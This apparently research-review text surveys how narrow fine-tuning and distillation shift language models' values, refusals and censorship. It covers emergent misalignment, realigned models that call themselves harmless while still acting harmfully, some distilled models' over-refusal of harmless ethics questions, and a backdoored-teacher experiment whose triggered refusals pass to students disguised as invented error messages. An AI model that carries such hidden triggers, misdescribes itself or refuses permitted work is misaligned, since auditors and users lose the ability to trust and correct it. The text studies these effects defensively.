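A rise from 50% to 75% is a shift of 0.5, because the behaviour has moved halfway to its maximum. The table shows the average shift across all datasets and the percentage-point change in general ability.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
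| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Training on good answers to the same prompts caused almost no shift, so the bad answers were responsible. Some of Ministral's large shift may reflect lost ability rather than changed values. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because LoRA adapted the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. Size made no clear difference here. Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, but their two consistent cases both had more than 200 billion weights, far more than any model in the table.

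A single misalignment rate can also hide a change. On average across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18.

### Why narrow training has broad effects

One explanation is that the training strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal states into many simpler features (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One feature that became more active after training on bad answers also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model's internal states caused misalignment, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

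On this account, insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious character than from a helpful assistant, so training on such code strengthens the malicious character and its other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

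Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue instead that the misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured this resemblance inside the model before fine-tuning:

$$d(q) = 1 - \cos(h_q, \bar{h}_{\text{train}})$$

Here $h_q$ is the model's internal state for a test prompt, $\bar{h}_{\text{train}}$ is the average state for the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average Spearman correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the later answers was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Models that were told to act as an evil character did not show this pattern.

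Content written as code caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the same content written as advice.

These results are evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona, but they don't rule out the persona explanation. In the OpenAI experiments, changing the features directly changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation. An evil persona could still be part of the mechanism if it appears mostly in situations that resemble the training data.

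Training for too long also contributes to misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein tested their models throughout training and found that it usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the gain on the task. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't inspect intermediate versions, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

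### How few examples reverse it

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. The same number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours remained more common than they had been before the fine-tuning on insecure code.

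Retraining a misaligned model can also appear to repair it more fully than it does. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) retrained misaligned versions of GPT-4.1. Afterwards, the smaller versions described themselves as less harmful and expressed fewer harmful intentions, but they still behaved more harmfully than their descriptions suggested.

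Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply after 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. The study used one model and one main dataset, but it shows that a repair set should match the original data in length and style before anyone attributes the repair to the set's content.

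Misalignment can also remain in situations that resemble the training that caused it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model passed the ordinary tests for misalignment, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt included an instruction to format them as Python code.

When good and bad data were mixed from the start, ordinary tests missed most of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on data that was 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers in those tests, but with the Python prompt, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. The original teaching control was also less harmless than it had seemed. When questions mentioned preparing a class, GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

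### Training on local values

A developer who trains a model on local data may hope that it will take on local values. Most of the evidence comparing models before and after training comes from training on survey answers rather than on newspapers, public records or other local text. In many of these tests, the model is asked to answer as a particular type of person, such as an elderly Polish woman. The tests therefore measure how well the model imitates a group, and the values it expresses in that role may differ from those it shows by default.

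Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared American, Polish and Chinese models with World Values Survey respondents from the same three countries. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the response scale for the model's distribution to match people's. For a question with $N$ ordered options, the distance on a scale from 0 to 1 is

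$$\hat{W}_1 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_{\text{model}}(k) - F_{\text{people}}(k)\right|$$

$F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or below. Suppose people split evenly between the first two of four options and the model always chooses the first. Half of the model's answers would have to move one step, which gives a distance of 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

None of the models matched its home country best. Qwen3-4B, the Chinese model, did worst on Chinese respondents, with a distance of 0.436. Czolgowski and Iyasele then used LoRA to train on the five worst-matched groups, using fewer than 1,200 examples. The distance fell by 16.8% for Bielik-11B, the Polish model, and all five groups improved. But the training moved part of the error to another group, and the model's worst matches shifted from elderly Americans to elderly Chinese people.

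Fine-tuning can also improve a model's average match to people's answers while making its own answers less varied. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained Tulu 3, a 70B model, on 15 survey questions and tested it on six others in 12 countries. The share of individual answers it predicted correctly rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of its answers fell from 64% to 50% of the spread among real people. For Nigeria, the tuned model's spread was only 11% of the real one, so it gave nearly everyone the same opinion.

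Much of the variety in the model's answers had disappeared before the survey training began. The base model's answers had 122% of the spread of people's answers, but the first stage of post-training reduced this to 59%. A developer who starts from an aligned model therefore gets a narrow range of opinion, which survey training may narrow further.

The change carries over poorly to other kinds of task. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, trained a separate LoRA adapter on survey data for each of ten cultures and tested whether the adapted models could identify text that each culture would find offensive. The training lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.0 to 28.0. The base version's score rose from 23.8 to 27.2, but it also gave fewer unusable answers, so some of the gain probably came from following instructions better.

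There was little sign that the training had captured each culture's values. If it had, the Korean version should have done best on Korean text, the Turkish version on Turkish text, and so on. Adding short stories about local customs made the versions more distinct. Llama's score rose from 0.76 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means every version is the best on its own culture.

The language of the training data can also affect a model's general knowledge. On one test, the Greek version of Llama scored 46.1 after training on English survey text and 36.3 after training on a Greek translation, while the Korean version did slightly better with a Korean translation. Neither Ziaei nor Adilazuarda and colleagues asked a tuned model the same survey questions in several languages, so a developer who serves a multilingual country would have to test whether the model gives the new answers in each one.

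### Whether trained character lasts

AI companies use character training to give an assistant stable traits, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of the method and used it to give three small aligned models 11 different characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. Each model first learned from a teacher's answers in the chosen character. It then wrote 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself, and was trained on them.

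The new characters were hard to remove with prompts. When the researchers told the models to stop role-playing, the trained characters persisted better than characters set by a system prompt. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model continued the conversation. A classifier then identified the character from the continuation. For Llama, it scored 0.95 out of 1 after the full training and 0.79 when the model had learned only from the teacher.

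These tests changed only the prompts, not the weights, so they don't show whether a character would survive further fine-tuning. The experiment suggests it might not, because the three models already had characters from their makers, and a modest amount of LoRA training replaced them. The average correlation between the models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before this training to 0.87 after each had learned the loving character.

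Other studies suggest that trained character is easy to change. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on examples of an evil character caused stronger misalignment than training on incorrect advice did, and damaged general abilities less. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that were best aligned at the start lost the most alignment, although those models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

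The best evidence that a model's values can withstand fine-tuning comes from reinforcement learning. When OpenAI's researchers rewarded bad answers, models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than models with it. In supervised fine-tuning, safety training made no meaningful difference. A model's original behaviour may matter more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

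### Traces that an auditor can read

Narrow fine-tuning changes a model's internal states, or activations, even on text that has nothing to do with the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced a way to read these changes, called the Activation Difference Lens. It runs the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of web text and averages the difference between their activations at each of the first five token positions:

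$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x)\right)$$

An auditor can convert this difference into related words, or add it to the model's activations and see what the model writes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments". With the difference added, the model recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

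The researchers gave this activation information to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out how 33 models had been trained. With five test prompts per model, it identified the general purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation information did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The method also worked when the researchers compared a fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the aligned model it was fine-tuned from, so an auditor may not need the exact starting point. The auditor needs both sets of weights, which rules out models available only through a paid service.

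The traces seem to be a form of overfitting, because every training example shares the same subject. Mixing ordinary web text into the specialised text weakened them, and the agent usually failed when the two were mixed in equal amounts. More realistic specialist training also left weaker traces, and general chat training left few or none, so finding no traces is poor evidence that a model is unchanged.

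Even clear traces of fine-tuning in a model's activations may reveal the subject of the training without showing whether the model's values have changed. The activation information alone revealed bad training data or strange behaviour in three of six models with emergent misalignment. Looking for a known warning sign may work better. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the usual tests found any misaligned answers.

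## Whether refusals pass from teacher to student

Fairly clear evidence shows that distillation on harmless data weakens the refusals of a student that starts as an aligned model, often about as much as ordinary fine-tuning does. A student that starts as a base model must learn most of its refusals from its teacher. It is harder to predict whether a teacher's refusals will transfer to a student. In one experiment, training on a strong teacher's refusals made students less safe.

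### The student's own refusals

In September 2026, Budathoki and colleagues distilled three aligned students from larger aligned teachers in the same families: Llama (8B to 3B), Gemma (9B to 2B) and Qwen2.5 (7B to 3B). They used about 11,400 harmless examples from Dolly. Half of the loss came from predicting Dolly's answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities.

They trained two versions of each student, one with every example in the chat template and the other with plain text that had headings for the instruction and the response. They tested both in the chat template, because people normally use the models that way. The table gives harmful compliance in percent. The last column is for students fine-tuned on the same examples in the chat template, without a teacher.

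| Student | Benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | Fine-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
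| Qwen 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 41.7 |

Distillation in the chat template raised harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench in all three students, but the increases varied widely. Gemma's compliance rose by 35 points on SORRY-Bench and 8 on HarmBench. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, no student's compliance rose by more than about 8 points.

The last column suggests that the teacher caused only part of the damage. Fine-tuning without a teacher weakened refusals as much as distillation did for Qwen, and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. Distillation was clearly worse only on HarmBench, for Llama and, to a lesser extent, Gemma. Dolly had also weakened refusals in most of the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on it.

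Aligned teachers did not protect the students, because the teachers supplied probabilities only for harmless examples. Their own refusals may also have weakened before distillation. One table in the paper lists the teachers as fine-tuned, and fine-tuning the 9B Gemma model in the chat template raised its compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%.

### The chat template

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that aligned models link refusal to the template's control tokens. Training on thousands of harmless answers that follow these tokens could weaken the link. To find out whose template mattered, they varied the teacher's and student's templates separately for Llama and Gemma. The table again gives harmful compliance in percent.

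| Who used the chat template | Llama, HarmBench | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29.8 | 27.4 | 14.3 | 19.2 |
| Teacher only | 11.4 | 26.4 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| Student only | 13.4 | 28.3 | 12.8 | 18.3 |
| Both | 39.8 | 30.9 | 19.6 | 51.4 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their results support a weaker claim. Using the template only for the student raised compliance by 1 to 2 points, and the largest increases appeared only when both models used it. Students with mismatched templates may also have kept refusing simply because they learned less from the training in general. The paper gives no task scores for those runs.

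Llama's 29.8% with no template on either side is hard to explain. Two other versions of the distillation loss gave about 12.5% in the same format, so the high figure may be a quirk of one run.

Training on plain text can help keep a student's refusals, but the students learned the task less well. Llama's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 19.8 to 24.8, compared with 29.0 when it trained in the chat template. The protection also depended partly on the test format. When the researchers sent the SORRY-Bench requests as plain text, the Llama student trained on plain text complied with 50.6% of them, up from 35.2% before distillation. Gemma's compliance rose from 19.9% to 41.0% and Qwen's from 44.9% to 57.7%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the template, so a developer should test refusals with and without it.

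Mixing the formats was a poor compromise for Gemma. When half of the examples used the template, the model's compliance on SORRY-Bench still rose to 38.9%, about two-thirds of the full increase.

Distillation in the chat template also brought the students' internal states for harmful and harmless prompts closer together. The distance between the average states fell from 369 to 176 in Gemma, from 118 to 83 in Qwen and from 20.4 to 18.5 in Llama. After training on plain text, it changed by less than 7% in every student.

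The meaning of this result depends on where the researchers measured the gap. In the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues probed, the gap survived at the end of the request but shrank at the end of the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues don't say which token they used. They probably measured at the end of the template, because they ran every prompt in the template and used the last token for a related plot. If so, the students may still have recognised harmful requests just as well as before.

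The gap also predicts compliance poorly across families, since Llama lost the least separation but had the largest rise in compliance on HarmBench. Within a family, the remaining signal still affected compliance. When the researchers removed it from the students trained in the chat template, compliance on 40 harmful prompts rose from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. Compliance fell in Llama, mainly because many of the answers became incoherent.

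### Harmless answers from a medical teacher

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, trained Llama-3 8B on 25,000 answers to ordinary medical questions from Meditron-7B, a medical model. They then sent 50 harmful medical prompts to the student, the teacher and the untuned Llama model. Llama Guard flagged 86% of the student's answers as unsafe, 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the untuned model's. On 5,000 machine-generated prompts, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%.

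The student clearly became less safe, but the experiment is weak evidence about what happened to the teacher's refusals. Meditron declined 86% of the 50 prompts by one measure, but 66% of its answers were unsafe by another, so at least half of the prompts must count as both declined and answered unsafely. The untuned Llama model already answered 78% of the prompts, so it had few refusals to lose.

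It is also unclear how much the student copied. On harmless questions, its answers were less similar to Meditron's than the untuned model's were (0.42 against 0.50 on a common similarity score). Jahan and Sun did not train a comparison model on medical answers written by people, so they cannot rule out that any harmless medical data would have had the same effect.

### Copying refusals directly

A developer can instead ask the teacher harmful questions and train the student on its refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected its answers to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and used LoRA to train three aligned students on those answers. They then tested the students on a separate set of 3,150 harmful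 prompts, also in ten languages. On this set, o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time.

All three students gave more unsafe answers after this training. The researchers then sorted the teacher's answers and trained new students on the simple refusals alone. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Student | Before | All of o1-mini's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
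| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Over repeated runs, the increases after training on all the answers were statistically significant for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama. Full fine-tuning gave a similar result for Gemma, and lower learning rates did not produce a net improvement. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion weights, also became 0.9 to 8.4 points less safe.

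The difference between the last two columns suggests that the content of the teacher's answers matters. A language model classed 57% of these answers as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject while trying to stay harmless. Some boundary answers handled risky role-play, and others explained which multiple-choice option was safe. A student that copies such answers learns to discuss the subject but may not learn where the teacher would stop.

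Removing the boundary answers also made the training set smaller, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues did not compare it with a random set of the same size. But training on all the answers lowered the students' school mathematics scores by 4.6 to 7.8 points, and Llama and Qwen scored about as low after training on simple refusals alone. Since the smaller set did about as much damage to their mathematics, the reduced amount of training probably doesn't explain the recovery in safety.

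The researchers propose two further causes. Students may amplify the teacher's few unsafe habits, and they may forget some of their own safety training. The experiment provides little direct evidence for either, although the students' loss of mathematical ability shows that they did forget some things.

Some of Qwen's increase in unsafe answers may have come from better language skills. Before training, 87% of its answers in Swahili were incoherent or irrelevant, and the judge did not count these as unsafe. After training, Qwen gave fewer incoherent or irrelevant answers in Swahili and Javanese, and more unsafe ones. Neither language was in the training data. Llama became slightly safer in both languages.

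Reasoning teachers cause a similar problem, because their reasoning may discuss the harmful request at length before they refuse. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students trained on a reasoning teacher's supposedly safe answers still gave harmful ones. The teacher's reasoning sometimes overlooked the harm, went back and forth on whether to help, or included dangerous details. Removing every example with any of these faults would have left only 6.6% of the data.

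Students don't always inherit a teacher's over-refusal. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students became safer without refusing harmless requests.

### Students of reasoning models

DeepSeek's six R1 students are the most widely tested case, but the results are easy to misread. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared each student with an Instruct model of the same size and family. The recognition column gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions about risky content that the model answered correctly. The other columns give the percentages of risky questions that it refused and that it answered harmfully. Each cell lists the Instruct model first and the R1 student second.

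| Size and family | Recognition | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |

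Zhang, Lei and colleagues describe a general decline in safety, though their results are mixed. Refusals changed by less than 5 points, and four of the six students gave fewer harmful answers than their Instruct counterparts. But recognition fell in the four largest Qwen and Llama pairs other than the 8B pair, and all six students became worse at recognising discrimination.

Five of the students started from base models and never had the refusals of the Instruct versions, so the Instruct results don't show how these students behaved before distillation. They still refused 59% to 63% of the risky questions. Some of these refusals may have come from the general examples in DeepSeek's training collection, and some from the base models, which the researchers did not test. The 70B Llama student started from the Instruct model in the table. After distillation, it refused slightly more risky questions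 and gave about half as many harmful answers, but it got worse at recognising risky content.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result than the Chinese test. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the harmful compliance rate was 20% for Instruct models and 80% for distilled reasoning models. The harder prompts may account for much of the difference between the two tests. The teacher, R1, was also easy to attack, complying with all 50 harmful prompts in an earlier test by the security company Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania.

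The comparison by Kini and colleagues has the same weakness as the Chinese one. For example, they matched DeepSeek's smallest student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, although that student started from a mathematics base model. In their other tests, distilled models refused more often than Instruct models in some situations and less often in others. They refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for Instruct models. They declined only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining was the better response, compared with 25% for Instruct models. Distilled models also revealed personal details less often, at a rate of 50% compared with 97% when examples in the prompt encouraged such leaks. They used toxic language only slightly more often.

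Some evidence suggests that students copy how a reasoning teacher arrives at a refusal. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning largely determined whether DeepSeek's 8B Llama student would refuse. The same pattern appeared in the 7B Qwen student. The students started from different weights but learned from the same teacher's text, so that text is a likely source of the pattern. The paper suggests that such students may copy the form of deliberation without all of its function.

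### A refusal tied to a trigger

The experiments so far mix refusals the student learned from its teacher with refusals it already had. In October 2026, Mansurov and colleagues avoided this by giving teachers a refusal that no student would already have. They trained a backdoor into each teacher, so that it refused with a fixed sentence when the prompt contained a trigger and answered normally otherwise. The triggers were the invented word "BadMagic", the numbers 86465 and 19152, and the common words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the prompt. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and at most 5.5% of prompts without one.

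For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers on questions from GPQA or from ARC-Challenge, a school science test. They distilled both kinds of teacher into students of the same size and into smaller ones, using Qwen3 and Gemma models. The students learned from the teacher's answers to 3,000 Dolly questions or from its continuations of 3,000 number sequences. With each dataset, students received either the text alone or the text and the teacher's logits. Neither dataset contained the benchmark questions or any examples of the backdoor.

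The table gives averages over the four students, in percent.

| Distillation | GPQA score | ARC-Challenge score | Refusals, common-word trigger | Refusals, all four triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 72.7 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Numbers, text | 29.4 | 75.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Numbers, logits | 28.2 | 74.7 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Dolly, text | 31.1 | 75.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Dolly, logits | 31.1 | 75.2 | 57.5 | 31.0 |

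Benchmark knowledge passed through all four channels on average, while the backdoor passed almost entirely through logits. A Gemma student the same size as its teacher had the highest rate of triggered refusals, 85.5%, with Dolly logits and the common-word trigger. Under the same conditions, the smaller Gemma student refused 56.5% of prompts, and the two Qwen students refused 69.0% and 19.0%.

The benchmark result is less uniform than the averages suggest, with stronger evidence from ARC than from GPQA. The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point, and the teacher had seen all of them in training. To check that the gains came from the teacher's benchmark training, the researchers also distilled the smallest Qwen student from an ordinary teacher. Number text from the benchmark-trained teacher raised that student's GPQA score by 3.5 points, while number text from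 the ordinary teacher raised it by 2.0, a difference of three questions. On ARC, text from the benchmark-trained teacher raised the student's score by 6.3 points, while text from the ordinary teacher lowered it by 2.6.

Almost all of the ARC gains were in Qwen students. Mansurov and colleagues point out that the larger Gemma student already scored 89.4% and had little room to improve. That doesn't explain why the smaller Gemma student, which started at 77.8%, never gained more than 0.4 points. Most conditions had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

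### Why text hides a conditional refusal

A teacher with a backdoor behaves normally on nearly all prompts, so its sampled answers look almost the same as those of a teacher without one. Suppose it has a probability $p$ of opening an ordinary answer with a refusal. The probability that $n$ sampled answers contain no refusal is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and the developer collects 3,000 answers, there is a 74% chance that none of them is a refusal. Logits can still show that small probability in all 3,000 answers. If the backdoor training raised $p$ from an even lower value, the student can learn from the increase without ever seeing a refusal. Benchmark training gives the student more to copy, even from text alone, because it seems to change the teacher's probabilities across many kinds of answer.

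The results for different triggers fit this account. The common words also appear in Dolly questions, so the student could learn how parts of the trigger changed the teacher's probabilities. When the larger Gemma student trained on logits for number sequences, it refused 35.0% of prompts containing 86465 but only 2.0% of those containing the common words.

"BadMagic" reached 41.5% in the same student through Dolly logits, so resemblance to the data can't be the whole explanation. That student started from the same weights as its teacher, so matching the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions may have pushed its weights in a similar direction, as in subliminal learning, where a student acquires a trait from unrelated data.

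Training on text may also have passed on the backdoor weakly. For the larger Gemma student, Mansurov and colleagues measured how likely each token of the teacher's refusal sentence was after a trigger. The typical probability rose from about 4% to 25% after training on Dolly text, and to 56% after training on Dolly logits. Some of the increase may be a general effect of training on Dolly, since they did not repeat this measurement with an ordinary teacher.

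The students refused in their own words and never repeated the teacher's sentence exactly, so a search for that sentence would have missed the backdoor. Sometimes they invented a reason. One declined to write a database query, saying that "BadMagic" was not a valid keyword, which an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary error checking.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that a behaviour tied to a trigger did not pass to the student, though the teacher had learned it only weakly. Ordinary safety refusals work in much the same way, with a harmful request as the trigger. A developer who collects only text from the teacher, and only on harmless subjects, should expect few refusals to pass to the student.

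### When the teacher is less safe

A teacher that has lost its refusals in general can pass on the loss through harmless text. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened the refusals of two teachers by different amounts and trained students on their answers to harmless prompts. They compared the change in the student's harmful compliance with the change in the teacher's:

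$$\tau = \frac{c_{\text{student}} - c_{\text{control student}}}{c_{\text{weakened teacher}} - c_{\text{normal teacher}}}$$

Here $c$ is harmful compliance, and the control student learned from the normal teacher. A ratio of 0 means none of the teacher's change reached the student, and 1 means all of it did.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student's compliance rose with the teacher's at every level except the mildest, where the changes were too small to measure reliably. The student's compliance was 25% when the teacher's was 59%, and 60% when the teacher's was 92%. The last pair gives a ratio of (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 0.61.

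The student of Llama-2-7B-Chat kept refusing for longer, complying with only 5% of harmful requests when the teacher complied with 45%. Once the teacher's compliance reached 94%, the student's rose to 25%, a ratio of 0.25. At the most extreme setting the ratio was 0.32, but that figure is less reliable because 19% of the teacher's outputs were incoherent.

These teachers differed from the normal ones on every prompt, which may be why their text passed on more of the change than the backdoored teachers' text did. König and colleagues used only 100 harmful requests, so the ratios are rough. Each student also started from the same weights as its teacher, and the ratios could be much lower for a student from another model family.

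## Whether political censorship passes to derived models

A Chinese model's political censorship can survive fine-tuning and pass to a student model through distillation. How much passes depends on the text the student learns from, the student's starting model and what the researchers count as censorship. Some students of censored teachers answer nearly every sensitive question, while one denied about a third of the facts in a test.

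### What Chinese models censor

Political censorship is a better test of inheritance than ordinary refusals, because most students already refuse to explain bomb-making before distillation starts. Models made outside China rarely decline to discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square, so if a Llama student starts declining, it probably learned this from its teacher. The censored subjects are also well documented.

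China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports and subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the other five models refused more than 2.8% of the time.

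All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language mattered much less than where the model came from. The gap between the two groups was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or general caution can't explain most of the gap on the more sensitive ones. The study is observational, so it doesn't prove that the regulations caused the refusals.

Censored models also give false answers. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China. Some of the inaccurate answers from Chinese models disputed the question, some left out key facts and others invented facts. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

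In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the city names and the word for the government to isolate the effect of the country. The four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The four American models refused 22.9%, 0% and 0.3% respectively. Kimi, one of the Chinese models, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but not in a Chinese one.

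The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused organising requests more often even when the activity supported the government. This pattern is much more specific than general caution, so it is easier to recognise in a student model. Overall, the Chinese models' extra refusals were 18 points more concentrated in political requests than in other harmful ones, but with only eight models the difference was not statistically significant.

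The models deflected in 23% of political answers in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A test of a derived model that counts only refusals would miss these answers. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a provider's filters as refusals, so their rates may overstate the censorship in the weights.

### DeepSeek's R1 and its students

R1 censors political questions even when people run it on their own computers, so at least part of its censorship is in the weights. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, call R1's behaviour local censorship, meaning that it censors subjects that comparable models discuss. To find examples, they collected questions about sensitive subjects from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They removed every question that any of three other models flagged as harmful, then kept the 10,030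 that R1 censored.

R1 censors all 10,030 prompts because the researchers selected them by its response. In 97.3% of cases it skipped its usual reasoning and recited a standard answer favourable to China, such as that Taiwan has been Chinese territory since ancient times. It refused outright in the other 2.7%. The researchers also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 subjects without selecting them by R1's response, and R1 censored every question on 66 of the subjects. When the original prompts were translated, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi.

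DeepSeek's six distilled students censored between 0.15% (the 70B Llama student) and 0.30% (the 32B Qwen student) of the same prompts, or about 15 to 30 prompts each, most of them about Tiananmen Square. In one example, a student wrote a few irrelevant lines of reasoning and then gave R1's stock refusal word for word. The students with a backdoored teacher had never repeated its refusal exactly, so an exact copy suggests that the data DeepSeek trained its students on contained a few censored answers. Naseh and colleagues consider this plausible but could not check because they did not have the data.

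The collection was mostly mathematics and programming, where R1 has nothing political to censor, which probably explains much of the low rate. The unfinished version of R1 that wrote the reasoning examples may also have been less censored than the final one. DeepSeek-V3, whose training data supplied some of the general examples, censored only 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts.

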